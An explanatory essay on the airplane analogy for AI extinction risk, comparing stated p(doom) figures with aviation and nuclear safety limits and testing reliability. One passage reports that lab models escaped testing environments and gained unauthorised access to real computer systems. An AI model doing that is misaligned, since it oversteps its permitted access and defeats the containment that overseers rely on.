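# Accepting a small chance of catastrophe: engineering comparisons, AI extinction estimates and decision theory

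## What does the plane comparison say, and what is it meant to prove?

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think that future AI systems could cause human extinction, either because people use them to build weapons or because people lose control of them. Many of these researchers estimate the probability, often at 10% or more. To explain such estimates to the public, writers commonly compare building advanced AI to boarding a plane whose own engineers give it the same chance of crashing. They argue by analogy that nobody should accept the AI, because nobody would board the plane.

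The best-known version appeared in March 2023 in a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). Yuval Harari is a historian, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the social effects of technology. They asked readers to imagine that half the engineers who built an airplane warn, during boarding, of a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone on it. "Would you still board?" they asked. They added that AI companies "are caught in a race to put all of humanity on that plane", which matters because humanity as a whole, unlike a passenger, cannot refuse to board.

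The "half" and the "10%" both come from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), for which AI Impacts, a research group, emailed people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences. It asked a random subset of them how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 10%. The essay gave the impression that more than 700 researchers had answered this question, but Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, counted 162, of whom 81 gave 10% or more. They had published conference papers and were asked about advanced AI in general, whereas the story of the plane suggests that they were asked about a particular machine they had built.

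### The return of the comparison in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, without calling it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazard carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

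Less than two hours later, according to time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)" could happen in the next few years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and to be made safe, now saw a "meaningful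 risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Within days, the plane comparison reappeared in Axios. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still did not know how to make it safe. Unlike in the 2023 version, the warning comes from a single official responsible for the product rather than an anonymous half of a profession, and it concerns the next generation of aircraft, so the plane at the gate may be perfectly sound. Both changes fit the facts better, since Hubinger holds such a post and was talking about systems that do not exist yet. Axios also pointed out a likely misunderstanding, because people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented,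 while people outside hear a safety alarm.

The warning reached far more people than earlier ones. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Earlier news had made people more receptive. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. But a warning's wide reach is poor evidence that it is true. Lichtenberg cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it.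 Such a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. People have continued to use the plane question. On 30 November, *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (BrooklynDad_Defiant!, 2026) applied it to the 10 to 20% chance of extinction given by Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate.

### Relatives of the plane

Other writers make the same argument with different comparisons. One version is that no regulator would license a nuclear reactor whose designers gave it a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Another cites the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986 after cold weather stiffened its rubber seals, as a launch that managers approved over their engineers' objections. The Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, went ahead although some doubt remained about whether it could ignite the atmosphere. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking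 everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares that decision to the release of new AI models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, prefers the comparison with Russian roulette. He told a reporter in February 2026 that governments are letting private companies play it "with every human being on earth", as quoted in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026). The comparison with risky surgery usually supports the other side of the debate, since a patient may sensibly accept a fair chance of dying in the operation if the disease would otherwise be fatal.

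### Risk, doom and probability

In engineering, risk combines how severe an event would be with how likely it is. *Duck, Duck, Black Swan*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines severity as the worst credible consequence if no safeguards were in place, and pairs it with the event's frequency. The plane comparison keeps the likelihood at 10% but raises the severity from a few hundred deaths to more than eight billion, so people who use it tend to think it understates the risk from AI.

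How severe the AI outcome would be depends on what people mean by "doom", which is less clearly defined than a plane crash. The shorthand p(doom) stands for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future, which everyone might survive. The choice of definition can more than double a person's estimate. In 2023 Christiano gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future in the same period. Both figures are in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) responded to the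 parenthetical phrase in Marks's post by asking what outcomes are similarly bad to extinction.

A failure probability also differs from a credence. A failure probability is the chance that a system will fail in a specified way per unit of operation, such as a flight-hour or a year of running a reactor, and engineers try to base it on tests and records. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and a person can hold one without data on how often the event happens. Statements of p(doom) are credences. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", as Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

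Credences about AI also often lack a fixed time frame. Hubinger's 10% covers a decade and the 2022 survey question had no end date, while the passenger's 10% covers one flight. The passenger's number is also conditional on the plane taking off, whereas a p(doom) usually combines futures in which governments step in with futures in which they don't. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objects to single figures because someone may give a high number either because they think disaster is unavoidable or because they think people could avoid it but probably won't. The relevant number for deciding whether to build is the probability of catastrophe if building goes ahead.

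Expected utility combines likelihood and severity by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. When the value is a simple count, such as lives, people generally call this expected value. If a plane carries 200 people and has a 10% chance of a crash that kills them all, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 200 = 20, although the actual number would be either 0 or 200. The mathematician Gowers (2026) applies the same arithmetic to extinction in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculating that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Decision theorists disagree about whether such a calculation should settle a decision when the possible loss is everything.

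### The argument in steps

The comparison works on an audience partly because it is so short. Written out, it has four steps:

1. Informed people state a probability p, for example 10%, that building advanced AI will end in an existential catastrophe.
2. Engineers would refuse to put into service a plane, or any similar system, with a failure probability of p.
3. Building advanced AI is like putting such a system into service in every respect that matters to the decision.
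4. So the building should stop until p falls.

A critic can attack any one of these and leave the others standing.

Most of the public argument in September was about whether the stated p deserves any weight. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of safety data, whereas there is no base rate for extinction caused by AI. Others suspect that the companies are advertising the power of their products. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with no company ties are just as worried, and that the leaders now giving these warnings gave them before they had companies to promote. This answers the charge of marketing fairly well, but not Shendruk's objection, because researchers with no company ties could also be guessing. Even if nobody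 has grounds for saying 10%, though, it doesn't follow that anyone has grounds for saying one in a million.

The claim about engineers is hard to dispute when p is 10%, but it becomes less obvious as p shrinks. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and says any sane passenger would decline. But Häggström would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of a fatal accident. The limit of acceptable risk therefore lies somewhere between these two figures, and the argument works only if p is above it.

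Sundin objected to the comparison in 2023 because there was no airplane. Nobody knew how to build superintelligent AI, so asking researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. This objection is somewhat weaker now that companies run autonomous agents that have broken into real systems, though nobody has built superintelligence. Häggström acknowledges several differences between his taxi and the release of an AI model. With AI, nobody has reliable estimates of the probability of catastrophe, the possible harms and benefits are both vastly greater, and the company has asked almost none of the people whose lives it may be risking. He thinks all of these differences call for more restraint. A defender of AI development would reply that the possible benefits are also far larger than five minutes saved, and would prefer the surgery comparison.

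The last step, from refusing the plane to halting the work, needs separate support, because a passenger who stays behind is safe whatever the plane does, while a company that stops is still at risk if a less careful rival continues. Coxon attributed this reasoning to his former colleagues, who "believe no one else will act responsibly", in the words quoted by TechSpot. It is a strong objection to one company stopping alone, but a much weaker one to a halt that binds every developer. Halting "until p falls" also requires some way of telling that p has fallen. Häggström would make developers show that the risk is small before deployment.

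### A weaker and a stronger conclusion

People use the plane comparison to support different conclusions. The weaker one is that the risk deserves serious attention. In 2023 many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gowers reached a similar position. He said he was far too uncertain to recommend a particular view of the danger, but he joined the advisory panel of a new safety institute because the stakes were high and he did not know how worried to be. The stronger conclusion is that the work should not proceed. According to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the entire field immediately. Harari and colleagues took a position between the two, wanting companies to move only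 as fast as safety allows and calling on world leaders to buy time.

The two conclusions need very different amounts of support. Someone who thinks the true figure is 1%, and who doubts that AI is much like a plane, can still accept that the risk deserves money and attention. To accept a halt, they would also need to judge how much risk is tolerable, what the world would lose by waiting, and whether a halt could last. An AI reporter writing in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's post left the public anxious and unsure what to do. That is roughly the reaction one would expect to an argument that establishes the weaker conclusion but only suggests the stronger one.

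A person can also want a halt without believing the extinction estimate. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport doubts that agents built on language models can by themselves become superintelligent or threaten humanity's existence. He still wants the companies to stop work on one kind of agent, which runs unsupervised for long periods with hacking tools and few safety checks, because of the ordinary harm it could do. He thinks the companies would lose almost no revenue by giving it up.

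## How do engineers decide what failure probability is acceptable?

No regulator would certify a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, but regulators don't require zero risk either. Making a machine safer takes money, weight or time, and each further reduction in risk usually takes more than the last, so somebody has to decide when the machine is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear regulators have defined "safe enough" numerically, and critics of AI companies now use those numbers. Comparing them takes care because one regulator measures risk per hour of flight and another per year of running a reactor.

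### How safety became a number

Until the 1960s, nuclear regulators judged a reactor mainly by the worst accident that its designers considered credible. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, objected that no sharp boundary divides credible accidents from incredible ones. Accidents come in every size, and the worse ones are mostly just rarer. He proposed plotting how often an accident might happen against how much radioactive iodine it would release, with a falling line to separate acceptable combinations from unacceptable ones. On logarithmic axes, the line had a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer (10<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 32).

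Most risk thresholds still pair a severity with a likelihood in this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looked at practice in other industries and found that thresholds with several such pairs seem much more common than those with one. Regulators very rarely set only a verbal limit such as "low risk".

Farmer's graph left open how high the line should be. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, tried to answer this by studying the risks people already accepted. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in Science in 1969, he assumed that society had, through trial and error, roughly balanced the dangers and benefits of familiar activities, so accident statistics would show which risks people accept. He estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as skiing, hunting, flying and using electricity, and compared them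 with the estimated benefit in money. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose than from ones imposed on them. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Starr's assumption of a balance is weak because people may live with dangers they have never heard of or cannot avoid. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents considered many of the existing risks too high. They tolerated more risk from voluntary activities, as Starr had found, but also from familiar ones and ones they felt able to control. Starr's factor of a thousand therefore probably reflects familiarity and control as well as voluntariness, so the direction of the effect he found is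 more reliable than its size.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) also quotes limits that Starr suggested for nuclear power. His upper bound was 10<sup>−4</sup> deaths per person per year (1 in 10,000), about the level of risk in everyday life. His design target was 10<sup>−8</sup> (1 in 100 million), about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. He thought that in a democracy engineers should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept.

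### The limits in aviation and nuclear power

In American aviation, the probability of a failure condition that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit applies to each kind of failure separately, although people often quote it as the permitted chance of a crash. It came from a rough calculation. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with around a tenth caused by faults in the aircraft's own systems. That gave a target of one in 10 million per flight-hour for all such faults together. Engineers then assumed that about 100 possible faults could destroy an airliner and divided the target equally among them, which left one in a billion for each.

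The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals say that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of accidental death for people living near a plant, and no more than 0.1% to their existing risk of dying of cancer. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident, so the first goal allowed a plant to add about 5 in 10 million per year. It is hard to check whether a particular design meets this goal, because the risk depends on the wind, the local population and how fast people evacuate. The commission therefore adopted a simpler working target, that damage to the reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

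Core damage is much less severe than most people imagine a "meltdown" to be. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted, but the building around it contained nearly all of the dangerous material. A separate American target, ten times stricter than the one for core damage, covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate.

British nuclear regulators limit the risk to individuals. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million per plant-year. For someone who lives beside a single plant, the risk per plant-year is the same as the risk per year.

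| What the limit covers | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition in an airliner (US) | 1 in 1 billion | flight-hour |
| Damage to a reactor's core (US) | 1 in 10,000 | reactor-year |
| Large early release of radioactivity (US) | 1 in 100,000 | reactor-year |
| Death of a member of the public, "unacceptable" above (UK) | 1 in 10,000 | year |
| Death of a member of the public, "broadly acceptable" below (UK) | 1 in 1 million | year |

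In high-risk industries, companies must usually show regulators that their activities keep risk below an acceptable level, according to *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI. A company estimates the risk and, if the estimate is above that level, adds safety measures and estimates again.

### Reducing risk between the limits

The two British figures create three bands. In the top band, above 1 in 10,000 a year, the operator must bring the risk down whatever the cost, or stop. In the bottom band, below 1 in a million, regulators don't normally press for more. In the middle band, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The idea goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel wall. The court held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the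 risk it removes.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying because of it. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year, or 0.4 over 40 years. A new safety system would halve the risk, preventing 0.2 deaths over that period. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the system is worth £400,000. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company could refuse to pay £1 million for it. Under ALARP it would probably have to pay, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. It could still refuse a system costing £20 million. The law sets no exact multiple, but British practice has tended to use factors of up to about ten, with larger factors for more serious risks.

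British rules for burying nuclear waste were similar. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* describes a requirement to keep the risk of serious harm to health below 1 in 100,000 a year, and to continue reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. These limits applied to the people most at risk because of where or how they lived, typically a group of a few to a few hundred.

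Koessler and colleagues list other tests besides numerical limits and ALARP, including using the best available technology and obtaining the consent of the people affected. They point out that each test reflects an ethical view that regulators rarely state. A numerical threshold fits most easily with concern for total welfare, but regulators can also use it to account for fairness. American rules for oil and gas sites, for example, set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

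### Accidents that kill many people at once

All the British limits above concern one person's chance of dying, so they are the same whether deaths are scattered or happen in a single catastrophe. Imagine a technology that gives each of eight billion people a 1 in a million chance of dying every year. It might kill about 8,000 people a year in separate accidents, or it might have a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everybody at once and otherwise kill nobody. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and is on the edge of the "broadly acceptable" band.

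To deal with this, regulators also look at societal risk, the risk of accidents with many victims. They plot it on an F-N curve, which developed from Farmer's graph. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are again logarithmic. The regulator draws a straight limit line, and a site's curve should stay under it.

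The slope of that line shows how much worse the regulator considers a large accident. With a slope of −1, an accident killing ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so accidents killing 100 to 1,000 people are allowed to cause about as many deaths in the long run as accidents killing 10 to 100. This gives every death the same weight, however many people die together. With a slope of −2, the larger accidents must be a hundred times rarer and are allowed to cause only about a tenth as many deaths in the long run, because the regulator gives much more weight to deaths that happen together.

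Britain and the Netherlands have used different slopes for industrial sites. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive said an accident killing 50 or more people was intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A line of slope −1 through that point is F = 0.01/N. The Dutch guideline was F = 0.001/N<sup>2</sup>, which has a slope of −2.

| Deaths in one accident | British line (slope −1) | Dutch line (slope −2) |
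|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

Supporters of the steeper line say that a big accident does damage beyond the deaths, because it overwhelms hospitals and can destroy a whole community. Critics object that a regulator who follows this line may spend so much on preventing one large accident that more people die in small ones. Starr had noticed that people also care how harm is distributed. One person disabled for a year seems worse to them than 365 people disabled for a day each, although the total is the same.

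These lines apply to single industrial sites, and nobody drew them with human extinction in mind. If we extend them to eight billion deaths, the British line allows a frequency of about 1 in 800 billion per year, and the Dutch line allows about 1 in 60 billion trillion. The two limits differ by a factor of a hundred at ten deaths but by nearly a hundred billion at this scale, so the allowed frequency depends almost entirely on the choice of slope.

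### Hours, years and lifetimes

"One in a billion" sounds 100,000 times stricter than "one in 10,000". To compare the aviation and nuclear limits properly, one has to convert them to the same period. If a machine has a probability p of failing in one period, its chance of getting through that period is 1 − p. Its chance of getting through n periods in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, provided that p stays the same and that one period doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

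1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

When the total risk over n years is small, it is very close to n × p, where p is the annual risk. For larger risks, multiplying gives too high a figure. A 10% annual risk over ten years comes to a total of 65%, but multiplying would give 100%.

Measured over the life of the machine, the limits for airliners and reactors are almost equally strict. If an airliner flies for 60,000 hours before it retires, and all 100 of its potentially catastrophic faults are exactly at the limit, its risk per hour is 1 in 10 million, and its lifetime risk of destruction by such a fault is 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>)<sup>60,000</sup>, or about 0.6%. A reactor that runs for 60 years with a core damage risk of 1 in 10,000 per year has a lifetime risk of core damage of 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−4</sup>)<sup>60</sup>, which is also about 0.6%.

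The total risk also depends on the number of reactors and the number of years. If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 risk of core damage per year, they would accumulate 10,000 reactor-years in 25 years, and the chance of at least one damaged core would be about 63%. A person who lived for 80 years at the British upper limit would have a 0.8% chance of dying because of the plant. Regulators knowingly accept these totals, but someone who sees only the yearly figure can easily miss them.

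The aviation target for all catastrophic system faults allows a risk of 1 in 5 million on a two-hour flight. A plane with a 10% chance of crashing on that flight has about 500,000 times the allowed risk, so engineers can reject it without agreeing on the exact standard.

### Russell's limit for extinction

Stuart Russell has tried to work out such a standard for AI. In a late 2025 interview with Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he said that if people accept a yearly meltdown risk of 1 in 10 million, the limit for extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

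He reached the same limit using a different argument that December, when he testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. He said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar events, and that humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the exchange.

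To compare a stated AI risk with a yearly limit, we can use the conversion formula in reverse. Hubinger's estimate is 10% within a decade. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%. That is roughly a million times Russell's looser limit and ten million times his stricter one.

Russell's own multiples have varied. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* hearing him say in Munich in January 2026 that the companies were "off by a factor of 10m", based on a risk of about one in ten and a limit of 1 in 100 million. The multiples differ mainly because the 10% risk is spread over different periods.

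| 10% risk spread over | Risk per year | Multiple of 1 in 100 million | Multiple of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 10 million | 100 million |
| 10 years | 1.05% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 100 years | 0.105% | 100,000 | 1 million |

The Munich figure fits the top row, where the whole risk falls in a single year, and the figures he gave Whitworth fit the bottom row. A p(doom) without a time span could fit any of the three rows.

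### What the extrapolation assumes

Russell used a meltdown probability of 1 in 10 million per year with Whitworth, and again in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *AI safety concerns highlighted at New Delhi summit*. In Munich he used 1 in a million. The American regulator's target for core damage is 1 in 10,000, a thousand times looser than the figure he uses most often. His figures are closer to those that designers of the newest reactors calculate for their own products.

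How much stricter the limit should be for extinction than for a meltdown is also a judgement. Russell makes it 10 to 100 times stricter, but extinction is worse than a meltdown by far more than that. In 2005 a group led by UN agencies estimated that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Eight billion deaths are two million times as many. On an F-N line of slope −1, a limit of 1 in 10 million for such a meltdown would become 1 in 20 trillion for extinction. Kent asked physicists for a still stricter limit, far below 10<sup>−15</sup> per year.

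The asteroid comparison is also lenient on AI. Under the American safety goals, a nuclear plant may add a thousandth to the risks its neighbours already face, and Starr aimed for a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards. Russell would let AI match the full risk from asteroids. But asteroids are only one part of the natural risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million per century, which agrees with Russell's figure. He put the total from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, a hundred times higher.

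So a critic could move Russell's limit a long way in either direction, but this makes no practical difference to someone who believes Hubinger's estimate. Suppose we start from the actual American target of 1 in 10,000 and apply Russell's own step, which gives a limit for extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. A yearly risk of 1.05% is still 1,000 to 10,000 times too high. Even if we ignored the special badness of extinction and treated AI as an ordinary hazard to each individual, the risk would be about a hundred times the British limit for a member of the public. That is well above the level at which operators can no longer justify a risk by saying they have done everything practicable, so Hubinger's assurance that Anthropic is trying its best would not count as a defence.

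The exact limit starts to matter for people who think the risk is much smaller. A 0.1% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1 in 10,000 per year, which is at the British limit for individuals but 10,000 times Russell's looser limit for extinction. Two people who agreed on that estimate could reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead, depending on how much worse they think it is for everyone to die at once.

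Russell's method also treats the danger as a steady yearly rate. Koessler and colleagues think that much of the risk may come from a few big decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. If so, a limit per decision would make more sense, as a space agency might set one per launch. With a yearly limit, a company could make one very dangerous decision look safer by averaging its risk over an otherwise safe century. Russell compares advanced AI to a plane that takes off with the whole world on board and never lands. On such a flight, a risk of 1 in 100 million per year adds up to about 1% over a million years.

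Perhaps this is why he sometimes asks for more. In January 2026 he told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for human extinction would presumably be "zero". That is easy to understand as a moral statement but would be useless as an engineering limit, because no test or calculation can show that a chance is exactly zero, and a regulator who demanded it would have to refuse every design. A developer could at least conceivably meet his figure of 1 in 100 million.

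It also leaves out the benefits. According to Koch, Russell said we accept the risk of a meltdown because the benefit of nuclear power is clear and its safeguards are quantifiable. Starr's results suggest people accept more danger when they expect to gain more, so someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might want a looser limit than Russell's. But Starr's cube rule came from activities with ordinary benefits and limited accidents, so it gives little guidance about a risk to everyone.

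A risk limit is useful only if someone can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that researchers cannot yet use the available techniques to give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave, of the kind that makers of jet engines and reactors can give. According to Stuart Russell, in a talk summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), AI companies conclude that governments should not impose numerical limits. He replied that this argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations". He is right under the rules for jet engines and reactors, because a designer who cannot estimate the risk has not shown that it is low enough, and doesn't get a licence.

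## How reliable are engineers' own failure probabilities?

The plane comparison assumes that engineers know how dangerous their machines are. They more or less do for airliners, because many similar planes have flown for a long time. But they have to calculate the danger of a new reactor or spacecraft before anyone can observe it, and some of these calculations have been far too optimistic. In the 1980s NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time the programme ended in 2011.

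### Calculating a failure that has never happened

Engineers usually estimate a system's failure probability through probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates it from the failure probabilities of the system's parts. They start with a failure, such as a reactor losing its emergency cooling, and work backwards to everything that could cause it, drawing the causes as a fault tree. Where any one of several events would be enough, they join the branches with an "or" and, if the events are rare, add the probabilities. Where several events must happen together, they join the branches with an "and" and multiply the probabilities. The probabilities for the parts come from tests and maintenance records.

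Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails to start 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, meaning that one pump failing doesn't make the other more likely to fail, the probability of losing both is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. If the reactor needs these pumps once every ten years, it should lose its cooling this way once in 10 million years. A full assessment adds up the estimates for a very large number of such sequences.

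Now suppose that both pumps stand in the same basement, and that in 1 emergency out of 10,000 a flood has disabled them both. The tree gains a branch for the flood, so cooling is lost if there is a flood or if A and B fail separately. The probability is now 0.0001 + 0.000001, or about 1 in 9,900. That is about a hundred times higher than the estimate without the flood. The flood accounts for 99% of it, so adding more pumps to the basement would barely help.

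| Pumps in the basement | Cooling lost, ignoring floods | Cooling lost, including floods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 900 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

The sociologist Downer (2017) writes in *The Aviation Paradox* that a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at Fukushima at once in 2011, although the plant's safety assessments had treated them as independent. Engineers call such a flood a common cause of failure. Downer also gives an example from aviation, where a plane has a spare engine in case it hits a bird, but birds fly in flocks and can disable both engines at once.

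Modern assessments allow for common causes, often by assuming that some percentage of a part's failures will also disable its identical backup. That percentage is hard to estimate because shared failures are rare. Engineers also can't explicitly model a cause that nobody has thought of.

### Why tests can't confirm very small probabilities

Engineers can check such a calculation by running the machine and counting the failures. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is again (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is now the probability of failure per trial. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would have made the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05 gives n × p ≈ 3, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. After 300 launches without a failure, for example, the chance of failure per launch could still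 be 1 in 100.

To show that a part fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies side by side would still take 340 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running, the expected wait for the first failure was 114 years.

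Software makes the problem worse. It doesn't wear out, so all its failures come from design mistakes, each of which shows up only when a particular combination of inputs occurs. Programmers find the mistakes that cause frequent trouble first, and after that each correction takes longer to find and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also calculate that if a program runs for some time without failing, such as 1,000 hours, someone with no previous opinion of it should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing.

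Multiplying failure probabilities, as with the pumps, can greatly understate the risk when separately written versions of a program fail together. Suppose three teams each write the same program and the computer goes with the majority, so that the system fails only when two versions are wrong at once. Butler and Finelli imagine that each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the system should fail about three times in 10 billion hours. If two versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours, the system fails over 300 times as often, yet there is about a 92% chance that a 100-year test would include no joint failure. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts, because some inputs are hard and different programmers get them wrong.

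The limit of one in a billion per flight-hour doesn't cover software faults, because regulators had no trustworthy way of estimating the probability of an error. The certification rules that Littlewood and Strigini discuss call for good programming practice instead. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

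Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. By Butler and Finelli's own arithmetic, this is also possible for a system that handles an input only once a month and can be tested very fast. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation resembles real use. A machine-checked proof can establish without any testing that a program meets its specification, but it leaves a similar doubt about whether the specification fits the world.

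### Why the figures for airliners hold up

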